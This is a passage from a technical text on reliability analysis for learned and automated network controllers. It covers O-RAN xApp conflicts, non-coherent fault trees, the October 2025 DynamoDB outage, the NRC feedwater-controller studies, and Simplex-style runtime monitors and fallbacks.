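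Most early solutions were qualitative or worked only near a particular operating point, as Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues (2013) note in *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*. They prove that projection keeps the whole system bounded from any starting point and for any command signal. The proof covers processes with a single main variable and a certain class of neglected responses, which includes the one Rohrs used. A bounded system does not grow without limit, but its oscillations can still be too large for an aircraft or a network. *Robust adaptive control in the presence of unmodeled dynamics* (2017) adds that adapting has a clear advantage over a fixed controller when the neglected responses have little effect.

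For the traffic balancer, projection could mean never letting g exceed 0.9. That stops the slow climb towards 1 and keeps the loop stable when measurements are one step old. If the measurements become two steps old, the stability limit falls to 0.62, and a bound of 0.9 is too high. The bound therefore has to allow for the longest delay the network will have. Getting it wrong is dangerous, as the MH-96 shows, since it also had a maximum gain. Nobody has an equally simple way to work out the bounds for a neural network with thousands of weights.

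An operator can avoid much of this by letting the xApp collect data but not change its own weights. Developers then retrain a copy, compare it with the old version, and install it only if it passes. The network adapts more slowly, but each version stays the same long enough for engineers to test it.

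## Several network functions acting on shared state

Even if an operator freezes an xApp's weights, the network around it still changes because other xApps and network functions act on the same cells. Their commands change what the xApp measures and the effect of its own commands.

These programs read the same measurements, such as each cell's load, and rely on the same stored records. For instance, the 5G core keeps a subscriber database, and the radio controller can log which xApp last changed each setting. The programs also adjust the same settings, such as a base station's transmission power. *AI-Powered Conflict Management in Open RAN* (Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz, 2026) puts the number of adjustable settings at more than 2,000 per cell. The programs also share a fixed amount of radio capacity, which a base station allocates in small units called resource blocks.

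Shared records can go out of date between when a program reads them and when it acts. *Experimental Classification of xApp Conflicts in O-RAN* (Sinha, Dzaferagic et al., 2026) reports this problem on a real base station with five phones. One xApp addressed each phone by a fixed index, but a phone's index can change when it reconnects. The base station rejected 11 of the xApp's 207 commands for this reason. Each time, it accepted the xApp's next round of commands.

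### Direct, indirect and implicit conflicts

The O-RAN Alliance, which writes the O-RAN specifications, sorts conflicts between xApps into three types. An energy saver, a load balancer and a handover tuner are enough to illustrate all three. The handover tuner adjusts when phones change cells so that fewer calls drop.

| Type | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Two xApps set the same parameter | The energy saver lowers a cell's transmission power and the handover tuner raises it |
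| Indirect | Two xApps set different parameters that affect the same result in a known way | The load balancer tilts an antenna and the handover tuner changes a signal margin, and both shift the line where phones change cells |
| Implicit | One xApp's parameter affects another's result in a way that nobody has recorded | The load balancer sends phones to a neighbouring cell while the energy saver is lowering that cell's power, so the phones arrive to a weak signal |

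Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz (2024), in *xApp-Level Conflict Mitigation in O-RAN, a Mobility Driven Energy Saving Case*, point out that an implicit conflict becomes an indirect one once someone detects it. By that definition, the last example in the table became an indirect conflict when an engineer wrote it down. An analyst can find direct conflicts from a list of which xApp sets which parameter, and indirect ones from a second list of what each parameter affects. A fault tree built from those lists will have no branch for an implicit conflict.

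Papers differ on where they draw the line between indirect and implicit conflicts. Wadud and colleagues criticize some of them, including *PACIFISTA* (Brach del Prever, D'Oro and colleagues, 2024), for calling a conflict implicit when the Alliance would call it indirect. This criticism does not fit the current version of *PACIFISTA*, which separates the two types by whether the dependency is observable. It then regroups the conflicts by whether one parameter affects another or two parameters affect the same measure of performance. Sinha and colleagues count a conflict as direct when the capacity guaranteed to one phone exceeds the share allotted to that phone's service, although these are two different parameters. Because of these differences, counts of each type are not comparable across papers.

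### What conflicts cost

The best-known measurements come from *PACIFISTA*, in which Brach del Prever and colleagues used Colosseum, a large radio network emulator, to reproduce a base station in Rome with six phones. An xApp built to maximise throughput delivered a median of about 4 megabits per second. An energy-saving xApp used about five of the 50 resource blocks. When both ran together, throughput was about half what the first xApp delivered alone, and the cell used more blocks than with the energy-saving xApp alone. Elsewhere, the paper reports a 32 per cent loss for what it describes as the same pair, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

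Even two xApps with similar allocations reduced broadband users' throughput by 16 per cent, but they gave low-delay traffic 51 per cent more blocks, and its queue shrank by 84 per cent. The more the xApps differed, the more the allocation swung back and forth.

The xApps behind these figures drew an allocation at random around a fixed average every 250 milliseconds, without any learning. *PACIFISTA* also examined three xApps trained by reinforcement learning, but these shared one goal, and the conflicts between them were mostly small. The evidence that learned xApps cause harm is therefore weaker than the headline losses suggest, and *PACIFISTA* did not test learned xApps with opposing goals.

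Later work covers other pairs of xApps. Wadud and colleagues (2024) simulated a network of four base stations and 100 phones. An energy saver set the transmission power to 2 milliwatts and a handover tuner then set it to 100 watts, a 50,000-fold difference that few real xApps would produce. A compromise setting reduced lost connections by about 17 per cent compared with applying whichever command came last.

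*Confidence-Aware xApp Conflict Triage in Open RAN* (Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz, 2026) describes a more realistic test, a simulation of 13 cells and 117 phones. One xApp requests more power where signals are weak, and an energy saver requests less. The triage software predicts the worst-served phone's signal after both changes, with a margin of error of 3.36 decibels based on its past errors. If the low end of that range meets the operator's minimum, the software allows both commands. If the high end falls below the minimum, it reduces or blocks the power cut. If the minimum falls within the range, it delays the cut for up to two half-second cycles and checks again.

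| | No management | Fixed priority for coverage | Triage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throughput (megabits per second) | 68.4 | 76.8 | 80.2 |
| Energy used (joules) | 4,513 | 4,426 | 4,396 |
| Decisions with the signal below the limit | 92.8 per cent | 78.5 per cent | 58.2 per cent |

Leaving the conflict alone therefore gave about 15 per cent less throughput than triage and used more energy. The margin of error covered 94.7 per cent of outcomes, close to its target of 95, but the service was still poor because the signal missed the limit in more than half of the decisions. The claim of 30 per cent fewer interventions also depends on not counting delays. In the run that Wadud and colleagues describe in detail, triage let only 19 of 400 conflicts pass unchanged.

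In their hardware test, Sinha and colleagues found 147 direct, 49 indirect and 11 implicit conflicts in 17 minutes. They provoked these conflicts, so the counts are weak evidence of how often conflicts arise in normal use. They guaranteed each of three phones 40 per cent of the cell, 120 per cent in total, while no service ever had a share above 39 per cent. They also doubt that all 11 implicit cases came from xApps interfering with each other, since changing traffic alone could have caused them. They did not measure what the phones' users lost.

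### Predicting a conflict from separate tests

Testing every combination of xApps at every speed would take too long, so it would help to predict the result from tests of each xApp alone. Brach del Prever, Mohamadi and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Conflict Impact on Performance in O-RAN*, do this for two xApps that set the same parameter. Let F₁(x) be the share of time that a quantity such as throughput is at or below x when only the first xApp runs, and F₂(x) the same for the second. If the xApps act every τ₁ and τ₂ seconds, the prediction for both together is

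F(x) = w₁F₁(x) + w₂F₂(x), with w₁ = (1/τ₁) / (1/τ₁ + 1/τ₂)

and w₂ = 1 − w₁. An xApp that acts every two seconds against one that acts every ten gets a weight of five-sixths, because its setting is in force for about five-sixths of the time.

A test of the method on Colosseum used three phones, an energy-saving xApp and a throughput xApp. For throughput, the largest difference between the predicted and measured shares of time was 8 to 17 percentage points, depending on how often each xApp acted. For resource blocks, the largest difference was 45 points, which occurred when the energy saver acted more often. The method predicted that the allocation would often be very low, but it rarely was, because the energy saver always left enough capacity for the traffic and changed the allocation by only three blocks at a time.

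The prediction assumes that neither xApp behaves very differently when the other is present. Reliability engineers most need to know about cases where feedback between the two is strong, but Brach del Prever and colleagues warn that the prediction may become less accurate in those cases.

The classifiers in *AI-Powered Conflict Management in Open RAN* correctly identified the type of conflict in 96 to 100 per cent of cases, in synthetic data with up to 50 xApps. But Wadud and colleagues took the correct answers from their own written rules. The result shows that a neural network can reproduce those rules about three times as fast, but it does not show whether the network can find a conflict that the rules do not cover. Their test in a network simulator contained only direct conflicts.

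### Two controllers that work only one at a time

All these conflicts reduce performance while every program is running, so a method that treats running programs as a success can give a very wrong result.

Suppose that two load balancers measure the same imbalance between North and South at the same moment, with fresh data, and that each removes 1.2 times what it measures. With one balancer running, each step leaves −0.2 times the imbalance, as before. With both running, the corrections add up:

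x(k+1) = x(k) − 1.2 x(k) − 1.2 x(k) = −1.4 x(k)

With neither running, the imbalance stays as it is.

| Step | Neither | One | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 10 | −2 | −14 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.4 | 19.6 |
| 3 | 10 | −0.1 | −27.4 |
| 4 | 10 | 0.0 | 38.4 |

The loads therefore settle only when exactly one balancer is up. Suppose that each is up 99.9 per cent of the time and that they break down independently. A block diagram with two parallel boxes gives an availability of

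1 − 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.999999

or 32 seconds of downtime a year. The true figure is the probability that one is up and the other is down:

2 × 0.999 × 0.001 = 0.001998

or about 0.2 per cent. The network is under control for 17.5 hours a year, all of them while one balancer is out of order. Better maintenance makes this worse. If each balancer were up only 99 per cent of the time, the pair would work for 2 per cent of the year.

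Each balancer's command would be right if the other were absent, whereas redundant copies that share a blind spot all give the same wrong command. Averaging the results of testing each balancer alone would also miss the problem, because the network would settle in both tests.

No operator would leave such a pair running for a year, since the swings would be obvious within minutes, but a milder version could last much longer. Suppose the balancers usually take turns, so that each works from a measurement that includes the other's correction, and the imbalance goes from 10 to −2 to 0.4. If they act at the same moment, and upset the loads, only a thousandth of the time, availability is 99.9 per cent, the same as a single balancer would have provided. If each balancer instead removed only 0.8 times the imbalance, both together would leave −0.6 of it at each step, the swings would die out, and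 the block diagram would be right.

### Coherent systems and NOT gates

Reliability theory calls a system coherent if a working component can never make it worse. To put this in symbols, let a and b be 1 when a balancer is up and 0 when it is down, and let φ(a, b) be 1 when the loads settle. In a coherent system, changing a or b from 0 to 1 never changes φ from 1 to 0. The two balancers break this rule:

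φ(0, 0) = 0, φ(1, 0) = φ(0, 1) = 1, φ(1, 1) = 0

Ordinary block diagrams, and fault trees that use only AND and OR gates on component faults, can describe only coherent systems. In such a tree, removing a fault can never cause the top event.

A defender of fault trees has a good reply, which is to add NOT gates. The top event "the loads do not settle" then has two branches under an OR gate. In one, A is down AND B is down. In the other, A is NOT down AND B is NOT down. The branches cannot both be true, so their probabilities simply add:

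0.001 × 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.999 = 0.998002

This leaves 0.001998 for success, exactly as before. A non-coherent fault tree can express the case perfectly well once somebody has identified it.

The hard part is identifying which xApps conflict. Wadud and colleagues estimate that 20 xApps which each adjust five shared parameters produce about 10,000 combinations to check, or just under 5,000 if each pair counts only once. Two xApps may also conflict in heavy traffic but not in light traffic. Brach del Prever and colleagues note that a throughput xApp gains nothing by using spare capacity when there is no demand for it, so in light traffic it behaves much like an energy-saving xApp. The branch for "both running" then needs a further condition about traffic, so the analyst again has to list the circumstances in which the xApps conflict.

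The operator can avoid the problem by letting only one balancer act at a time and keeping the other on standby. The system is then coherent again, as long as the mechanism that selects the active balancer works correctly.

### The DynamoDB outage of October 2025

The cloud provider Amazon Web Services (AWS) had an arrangement of this kind for DynamoDB, a database service that many of its other services depend on. Programs find DynamoDB through the domain name system (DNS), which turns names into the numerical addresses of machines. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains how automated processes that shared DynamoDB's DNS records erased them.

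A program called the DNS Planner regularly wrote a new plan listing which load balancers should receive traffic and how much each should get. Three copies of a second program, the DNS Enactor, applied the plans. They ran independently in separate zones so that losing one zone would not stop updates. Before applying a plan, an Enactor checked once that the plan was newer than the one already in force.

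Late on 19 October, one Enactor became unusually slow and kept retrying its updates. Meanwhile, the Planner wrote many newer plans, and another Enactor quickly applied one of them everywhere. That Enactor then started a routine clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one just applied. At the same time, the slow Enactor reached DynamoDB's main address for northern Virginia and, because its initial check was out of date by then, replaced the new plan with its old one. The clean-up then deleted the old plan while it was in use, which removed every IP address for the service. This also left the records in a state that no Enactor could update, so engineers had to repair them by hand.

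| Pacific time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:48 pm | The addresses disappear and new connections to DynamoDB fail |
| 12:38 am | Engineers trace the problem to the DNS records |
| 2:25 am | The records are complete again |
| 4:14 am | Engineers limit new work and start restarting the programs that manage physical servers |
| 5:28 am | Customers can start new virtual servers again, with restrictions |
| 9:36 am | Engineers turn off automatic failover for network load balancers |
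| 2:20 pm | The disruption ends for most services |

DynamoDB itself was back for everyone by 2:40 am. If those 172 minutes count as downtime, they equal almost 33 years of the downtime allowed under five-nines availability. The effects reached well beyond Amazon's customers. The messaging service Signal was unusable for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage*.

A chain of overloads followed. The programs that manage Amazon's physical servers must check in with each server every few minutes, and these checks depended on DynamoDB. When DynamoDB recovered, so many servers needed a new check at once that the checks timed out before they finished, and retries lengthened the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse". It was a metastable failure that lasted until engineers cut the incoming work and restarted the programs.

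Later, a health checker tested new virtual servers before their network settings had arrived, so it alternately marked working equipment as failed and healthy. The extra work slowed the checker down, and automatic failover then took working capacity out of service. Connection errors stopped when engineers turned the failover off. The failover was a working safeguard that made the service worse, which cannot happen in a coherent system.

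If the slow Enactor had crashed before reaching DynamoDB's main address, the newer plan would have stayed in place and the clean-up would have deleted only unused plans. A block diagram with three parallel Enactors would count the slow one as working. If each Enactor were up 99.9 per cent of the time, the diagram would predict that all three are down together for one-billionth of the time. NASA's handbook advises analysts to stop believing the number at that level.

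This outage involved no learned controller, so it is evidence about ordinary automation with shared records. The cause was a software defect that a fault tree could have included if anyone had known about it. AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it had corrected the defect and added protection against wrong plans. It also decided to limit how much capacity a load balancer can lose through failover, and to slow incoming work in the server-launch system when queues grow long.

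### Learners that change each other's environment

The Enactors at least followed the same rules every night. Controllers that learn can also change their rules in response to one another.

Suppose each of the two load balancers sets g, the share of the measured imbalance it removes, to the value that would have worked best over the past day. Alone, each would learn a g of 1, which removes the imbalance in a single step. When the operator switches both on, they remove twice the imbalance, so an imbalance of 10 becomes −10 and then 10 again. B's correction alone would have been enough that day, so A sets its g to 0, and B does the same because A's correction would also have been enough. The next day neither corrects the imbalance, so the best g for each would have been 1, and the cycle starts again.

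Each balancer has learned to respond correctly to the previous day's conditions, but those conditions included the other balancer, which has also changed.

Slower learning can prevent this. Let S be the sum of the two g values, which should be 1, and suppose that each balancer moves only a fraction a of the way to its best value each day. Then

S(next day) = S + 2a(1 − S)

so the distance between S and 1 is multiplied by 1 − 2a. It shrinks if a is below 1, and with an a of one half both balancers reach a g of 0.5 after one day and share the work perfectly. At an a of 1 they cycle for ever. A single learner would settle for any a below 2, and n learners settle only if a is below 2/n. A learning rule that is safe in a test with one xApp can therefore be unstable in a network with ten.

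Training the xApps together is another option. Brach del Prever and colleagues mention earlier work in which xApps learn as a team, but object that this needs coordination during training, whereas O-RAN vendors may train and publish their xApps separately.

Mutual adaptation also weakens the evidence for any one controller. The chance that A fails depends on B's current weights, so a Markov chain for A must include B's weights in its state, and A's test record loses some of its value whenever developers retrain B. Suppose ten xApps affect the same cells and developers retrain each one monthly, on different days. On average, one xApp changes every three days. By the 3/λ rule, three days without a failure support only a rate below one failure a day. Retraining all ten on the same date would give the operator a month of steady conditions, but if something then went wrong, engineers would have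 to consider all ten updates and the interactions between each pair.

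## Methods that extend or replace the classical ones

Engineers who need a failure figure for such a network can include the network itself, with its loads and delays, in the reliability model. Or they can restrict what the learned controller can do, so that a simple model becomes accurate enough again.

### Fault trees that keep track of order

Dynamic fault trees, which Dugan, Bavuso and Boyd described in 1992, are the smallest step away from the classical methods. They add gates that depend on the order of events, such as one that counts two failures only if they happen in a given sequence. For example, if a switch activates a spare when the main unit fails, a broken switch does harm only if it breaks before the main unit does. If both failures are rare and neither part is repaired, the two orders are about equally likely, so an ordinary AND gate gives about twice the true probability.

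For a dynamic fault tree, the analyst supplies the same failure rates as for an ordinary tree and gets the same kind of answer. The calculation is harder because software usually converts the part of the tree where the order of failures matters into a Markov chain, with the usual growth in the number of states. Zeller and Montrone say that companies rarely use dynamic fault trees because safety engineers would need training and have no established way of converting their existing models.

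One method uses ordinary fault trees for most of the system and Markov chains only where the order of events or repair matters. Each component has its own small tree or chain, whose inputs and outputs match the component's real connections. In the worked example, the first component's tree gives a failure rate of 0.6 per million hours, which becomes the rate of one transition in the second component's chain. That chain reaches its error state in two steps, which take 100,000 hours and 1.67 million hours on average, so its failure rate is one per 1.77 million hours, or 0.57 per million. The third component's tree adds 0.1 per million through an OR gate, for a total of 0.67 per million hours.

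Another example applies the method to the emergency brake of a radio-controlled car, which has one distance sensor and a spare. Each sensor stops detecting obstacles at a rate of 50,000 failures per billion hours, and the brake as a whole fails at a rate of 20.8 per billion hours. The chain gives that figure if somebody repairs a failed sensor in about eight hours. Without repair, the brake's failure rate would be 25,000 per billion hours.

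In this method, a shared cause can appear in only one chain, and that chain must capture the cause's whole effect on the top event. Otherwise the model produces no number. This makes the method hard to use for a network in which several xApps read the same measurements. The chains also do not include each cell's load, so they cannot reproduce the swings between North and South.

### Models that include the process

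The dynamic flowgraph method includes the controlled process in its model. The analyst divides each variable, such as a cell's load or the latest measurement, into a few ranges and fills in tables that give each variable's range from those of the others. Some tables take effect one time step later, to represent delays and feedback. Software then traces causes backwards from the top event, much as a fault tree analyst does, but also follows them through earlier time steps.

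The results are "prime implicants", which resemble minimal cut sets but can include any range of a variable at any step. Suppose the top event for the traffic balancer is an imbalance larger than the original surge. If the tables include late measurements, one prime implicant would be a 10-point surge, a first measurement that arrives on time and a second that arrives a step late. This is the sequence from 10 to −2 to −14. An analyst would be unlikely to think of this combination, and an ordinary fault tree could not include a measurement arriving on time among the causes.

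Cell-to-cell mapping works forwards instead. The analyst divides the possible conditions of the process into regions called cells (unrelated to radio cells), such as the 400 combinations of load ranges for North and South. For each region and each combination of working and failed components, a simulator runs for one time step from many starting points. If 70 of 100 runs end in the neighbouring region, the probability of that move is 0.7. If a link also has a one-in-10,000 chance of failing during the step, the probability of making the move and losing the link is 0.00007. The chance of failure can depend on the region, for example if a server fails more often when overloaded.

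These probabilities form a Markov chain. Solving it gives the probability of each top event over time and the sequences that lead to it.

The NRC's *A Benchmark Implementation of Two Dynamic Methodologies for the Reliability Modeling* (2009) describes a practical limit for each method. For a system about as complex as a reactor's feedwater controller, the flowgraph method can search at most three or four time steps completely with reasonable effort. That would be enough to find the balancer's first overshoot, but not the 25-point swing at step 9. Cell-to-cell mapping can follow more steps, but only if the analyst narrows the starting conditions, and at the time nobody had a practical way to run it backwards on a model of that size.

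Neither method requires engineers to read a learned controller's function, because they can run the controller and record what it does. But there can be too many cases to record. A controller with 12 measurements, each divided into five ranges, needs a table with about 244 million rows. Even then, as with load ranges in a Markov chain, the command can change within the ranges that a single row covers, and the table would not show where.

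### Two studies of one feedwater controller

The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, had both kinds of method tried on nearly the same system, a digital feedwater controller for a pressurised water reactor. The controller keeps the water in a steam generator between two levels, using a main computer, a backup computer, and smaller controllers for the valves and the pump. A team led from Ohio State University modelled it with the two dynamic methods, while Brookhaven National Laboratory used fault trees and Markov chains that left out the plant's physics.

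The Ohio State team began with a proof of concept, the NRC's *Dynamic Reliability Modeling of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems* (2007). Their fuller 2009 study followed the controller through a 24-hour manoeuvre in which reactor power rose from 70 to 78 per cent, stayed there for eight hours and came down again. The two dynamic methods gave consistent results and revealed behaviour that a static fault tree would miss. If the main valve sticks while power is rising, the water level usually ends up too low, but it can end up too high if it started 1 per cent below normal.

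The team then added its results to an existing risk model of a whole plant. The digital controller introduced new accident sequences, but their estimated contribution to the risk of core damage was modest. These estimates are preliminary, according to the NRC's report. They exclude design errors in the software and shared causes that could disable several control systems at once.

Brookhaven's first report for the NRC, *Traditional Probabilistic Risk Assessment Methods for Digital Systems* (2008), concluded that fault trees and Markov models "appear to be useful" for digital systems, within limits. The second, *Modeling a Digital Feedwater Control System Using Traditional Probabilistic Risk Assessment Methods* (2009), identified some of those limits. At the level of individual signal converters, the engineers could not work out by reasoning alone which combinations of faults would stop the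 controller, so they built a simulator that ran the controller's actual software and tested it with single faults, then pairs, then triples.

The order of the faults mattered, because a fault that stops the controller by itself may do nothing if another fault has come first. The engineers therefore replaced the fault tree with a Markov chain for the calculation, and cut the chain off at three faults because longer sequences added very little. The simulator also exposed two design weaknesses that the plant's own hazard analysis had missed, one involving signals with different delays.

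| | Dynamic methods | Traditional methods |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | Water level too high or too low | Loss of automatic control |
| Physics of the plant | Simplified model | None |
| Controller software | Simplified model | The actual program |
| Period | 24-hour manoeuvre | One year at full power |
| Design errors in software | Left out | An arbitrary small rate |

Brookhaven estimated about 0.08 losses of automatic control a year, or one in 12 years, with a 90 per cent range from 0.012 to 0.26. The plant on which the model was mainly based had recorded one such loss in 30 reactor-years, which the NRC's report describes as compatible with the estimate. The estimated rate gives 2.4 losses in 30 years for one controller, but the modelled reactor has two, one for each steam generator, so a fairer expectation is nearly five. One loss is low by comparison, though still within the wide range.

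For an eight-hour period, Brookhaven's figure works out at roughly one in 10,000, the same order of magnitude as the dynamic results. The two teams defined failure differently and made different assumptions about the power supply, so this similarity does not show that modelling the physics makes no difference. The dynamic team assumed that the computers and smaller controllers shared one power source, and the loss of that source dominated the results.

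Brookhaven judged that leaving out the physics had little effect and mainly made it hard to model signals that drift slowly, but this may understate the problem. In a second incident at the same plant, the valve controller's signal rose slowly, probably because of interference on poorly shielded cables, until operators shut the reactor down by hand. The NRC's report acknowledges that the model does not explicitly include this failure, although another entry arguably covers it.

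The traditional methods therefore remain useful, as long as engineers can simulate how the software responds to faults. Brookhaven expected little gain from dynamic methods for a protection system, which acts once and then needs no further feedback. The traffic balancer is the opposite case, because nearly everything it does depends on the result of its last command.

### Why neither study settled the question of data

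The NRC's 2007 report identifies the acceptability of failure data as the hardest problem to solve, and the later dynamic study leaves this problem out of scope. The study did produce some data through fault injection, in which researchers deliberately corrupted an emulated computer and counted how often its built-in checks caught the error. This measures how well a computer copes with faults but not how often they arise, which engineers still need to know.

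Brookhaven had to take its hardware failure rates from a public database that gave little information about where its records came from. For some parts, the sources disagreed so much that the estimates had very large margins of error. For shared failures, the team used a generic beta factor of 5 per cent. The NRC's report warns against using the results for regulatory or design decisions.

A more detailed model cannot make up for a missing rate and may need more rates than a simple one. In both studies, the biggest gap was the frequency of software design errors, which is the closest equivalent to the figure an operator needs for an xApp.

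*An Integrated Framework for Risk Assessment* (Bao, Shorthill and colleagues, 2022) combines a hazard analysis based on STPA with a fault tree, so that unsafe control actions appear beside hardware faults. The framework estimates the probabilities from the kinds of defects testers have found in the software. When test data are scarce, it uses a Bayesian network that draws on estimates of human error. Bao and colleagues describe their results as demonstrations based on very limited design information and test data. A learned controller would be even harder to assess this way, because many of its wrong commands come from its training, and testers cannot log those as coding defects.

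### The Simplex arrangement

The other strategy accepts that nobody can predict exactly what the learned controller will do. In the Simplex architecture, a high-performance controller runs the system while a monitor checks that this is safe. If it isn't, the monitor switches to a simple fallback controller that engineers can verify. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), Simplex was originally meant for testing complex new controllers on critical systems and for updating control software while it was running.

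Unlike the second xApp in a voting pair, the fallback does not have to be good at the same job as the first. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* treats this asymmetry as fundamental to the design. It is also the main advantage over ordinary redundancy, which leaves learned components vulnerable to shared design faults (*Synergistic Simplex*, 2026).

For the energy-saving xApp, the monitor could check that every phone has an alternative before the xApp turns off a carrier, and the fallback could leave both carriers on. For the traffic balancer, the fallback could be a fixed rule that removes half of the measured imbalance at each step. That rule is stable even when the measurements are two steps old.

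This makes a fault tree usable again. Suppose a learned controller proposes one unsafe action per 100 hours and the monitor misses one unsafe action in 1,000. An AND gate joins the two:

0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001 per hour

or one missed action per 100,000 hours. The fallback's own failures go under an OR gate with this. If it fails on one takeover in 10,000 and the unsafe actions cause a takeover every 100 hours, it adds 0.000001 per hour, and the total is one failure per 91,000 hours.

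The tree should also include false alarms. If the monitor steps in needlessly once every ten hours, the network relies on the fallback ten times as often for no reason. That adds another 0.00001 failures per hour and brings the total to one failure per 48,000 hours. A very cautious monitor is therefore safe only if the fallback is reliable.

The tree now needs four figures instead of an entry for every pattern of measurements that leads to a bad command. The monitor's rule defines what counts as unsafe. Retraining is also less disruptive, because it leaves the monitor and the fallback unchanged. Engineers would still have to check the monitor's miss rate, since a new version of the controller may make different kinds of mistakes.

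The miss rate takes the most testing to establish. By the 3/λ rule, the monitor must catch 3,000 unsafe actions without a miss to show at 95 per cent confidence that it misses no more than one in 1,000. If the controller produces one unsafe action per 100 hours, this takes 300,000 hours, as long as testing the original claim without a monitor. Adding the monitor saves testing time only if engineers can generate realistic unsafe actions on purpose, or can prove that the monitor's rule catches them all.

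### When the monitor and the fallback are not enough

The multiplication assumed that the monitor misses unsafe actions at random. Suppose instead that one unsafe action in ten happens under unusual conditions, such as a harvest crew whose idle phones send no signal reports. If the monitor reads the same reports, it may miss half of these while still missing only one in 1,000 of the rest. Its overall miss rate is then

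0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.0509

and missed actions occur once in about 2,000 hours instead of once in 100,000. A test made up of ordinary unsafe actions would never reveal this. The best protection is to give the monitor another source of information, such as the calendar rule about harvest weeks.

The fallback may also take over too late. Suppose South is overloaded and retries make the excess load grow by 20 per cent a step, while the fallback can move at most 4 points of load a step to another cell. If y is the excess in percentage points, then under the fallback

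y(k+1) = 1.2 y(k) − 4

An excess of 15 points shrinks to 14, then 12.8, and eventually disappears, while an excess of 25 grows to 26 and then 27.2. The controller can recover from any excess below 20 points, the level at which the retries add exactly as much as the fallback removes. Control engineers call this set of recoverable states the controller's region of attraction.

The monitor has to act before the excess reaches that line. If a bad command from the learned controller can add 3 points on top of the retries, the excess one step later may be 1.2y + 3. The monitor must therefore take over at about 14 points. If its measurements are one step old, it has to allow for two such steps:

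1.2 × (1.2y + 3) + 3 = 1.44y + 6.6

and the limit drops to about 9 points. A monitor designed for instant measurements would hand the fallback a network that it may be unable to save.

In that case the fallback's failure rate of one takeover in 10,000 depends on the state in which the learned controller leaves the network, so it is no longer a property of the fallback alone, and the fault tree has the same problem with feedback as before. Reachability analysis calculates the states that a system could reach in the near future, as in the example. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* describes real-time versions that fit the computing time available during operation.

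A wide safety margin reduces performance because a fallback takes over from the learned controller more often than necessary. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) limit this loss for mobile robots by providing several fallback controllers. Their system works out the safe region for the current conditions and can switch between fallbacks during recovery. It kept the robot safe when the researchers injected faults and when the main controller had learned by imitation.

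A robot's region of attraction depends largely on its own motion. In a mobile network, the region also depends on subscribers and on other xApps, which may have their own fallbacks. If two balancers switch to a fallback at the same time, both correct the same imbalance. If each removes half and the data are fresh, together they remove all of it. If the data are two steps old, their combined correction exceeds the stability limit of 0.62, and the swings in the imbalance grow even though both fallbacks work as designed.

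### Decisions with assumptions attached

Researchers have extended Simplex to several controllers by giving each one its own monitor. Belter and Głąbowski argue in their September 2026 paper that this is not enough for telecommunications, where controllers come from different developers, act at different speeds and change the conditions that each other's decisions depend on. A decision can pass its check and then become wrong before it is carried out.

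They propose an assurance layer between the controllers and the network. In their model, each control loop has an objective G, an observed state S, a set of available actions A, dependencies D and a priority P. A decision d has three parts:

d = (a, α, δ)

where a is the action, α the assumptions that make it acceptable, and δ the resources and other control functions on which it depends. The decision is valid at time t only if

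- the state of the network at t satisfies α, and
- the dependencies at t are still close enough to δ.

The use case resembles the one in North. An energy controller decides to switch off a carrier, assuming that demand is below a threshold, the remaining capacity is sufficient and no other function needs the carrier. All three assumptions hold, so the layer accepts the decision. Before it takes effect, a second controller predicts a rise in traffic and requests more capacity. The first decision is now invalid, although neither controller has made an error.

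The layer gives service priority over saving energy, so it changes "switch off" to "reduce power". The model allows five responses in all:

| Response | In the carrier example |
|---|---|
| Accept | Switch the carrier off as planned |
| Modify | Reduce its power instead |
| Delay | Wait until the predicted traffic has passed |
| Reject | Leave the carrier on |
| Roll back | Switch it on again if it is already off |

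Rechecking would have helped in the DynamoDB outage, where a program checked once that its plan was new and applied it long after it had become outdated. The second check has to come immediately before the action or be inseparable from it. Otherwise there is still a gap, though a shorter one, in which the plan can become outdated.

A learned controller does not output the assumptions behind its decisions, so Belter and Głąbowski suggest four ways to reconstruct them. Operators can attach fixed rules to every action of a certain type. The layer can record the network's state at the time of each decision and check again after any relevant change. Explanation techniques may show which measurements mattered most, and past results may show the conditions under which similar decisions worked.

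The recorded state is the most practical of these because it requires no access to the controller's workings, but it only detects changes. On the harvest night, the reports show an empty edge both when the xApp decides and when the layer checks, so the decision still counts as valid while the crew loses service. The fixed rule that every phone must have an alternative also fails if it relies on those reports.

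The model also doesn't define "close enough". Traffic changes constantly, so a strict limit would invalidate almost every decision, while a loose one would let through the decisions that the layer is supposed to stop. Finding the right limit for each kind of action requires experiments.

Time is another constraint. Deciding, checking and carrying out the action must all fit within the control loop:

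T(decision) + T(assurance) + T(enforcement) ≤ T(control)

An xApp's loop may last only 10 milliseconds, and a report can take about four milliseconds to arrive. Belter and Głąbowski would therefore run only the simplest checks before an action and do the deeper analysis in the background. If time runs out during a conflict, the layer rejects the lower-priority action. Comparing every pair of 20 control loops takes 190 comparisons, so they would use a map of dependencies to skip loops that have nothing in common.

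Belter and Głąbowski have not reported an implementation of this design. They list the delay it would add, the completeness of the assumptions and the handling of equally important controllers as open problems. Some actions, such as moving a running service to another site, are also hard to reverse. The most important figure missing for a reliability calculation is how many invalid decisions the layer would let through, which corresponds to the monitor's miss rate in the Simplex tree.

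### Assurance that changes during operation

The same idea can apply to the reliability claim itself. An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system meets its requirements. Engineers normally complete it before the system goes into service. Calinescu and colleagues published a method called ENTRUST in 2018 that, as Belter and Głąbowski describe it, combines modelling and verification at the design stage with more of both during operation, so that the argument reflects changes in the system and its surroundings.

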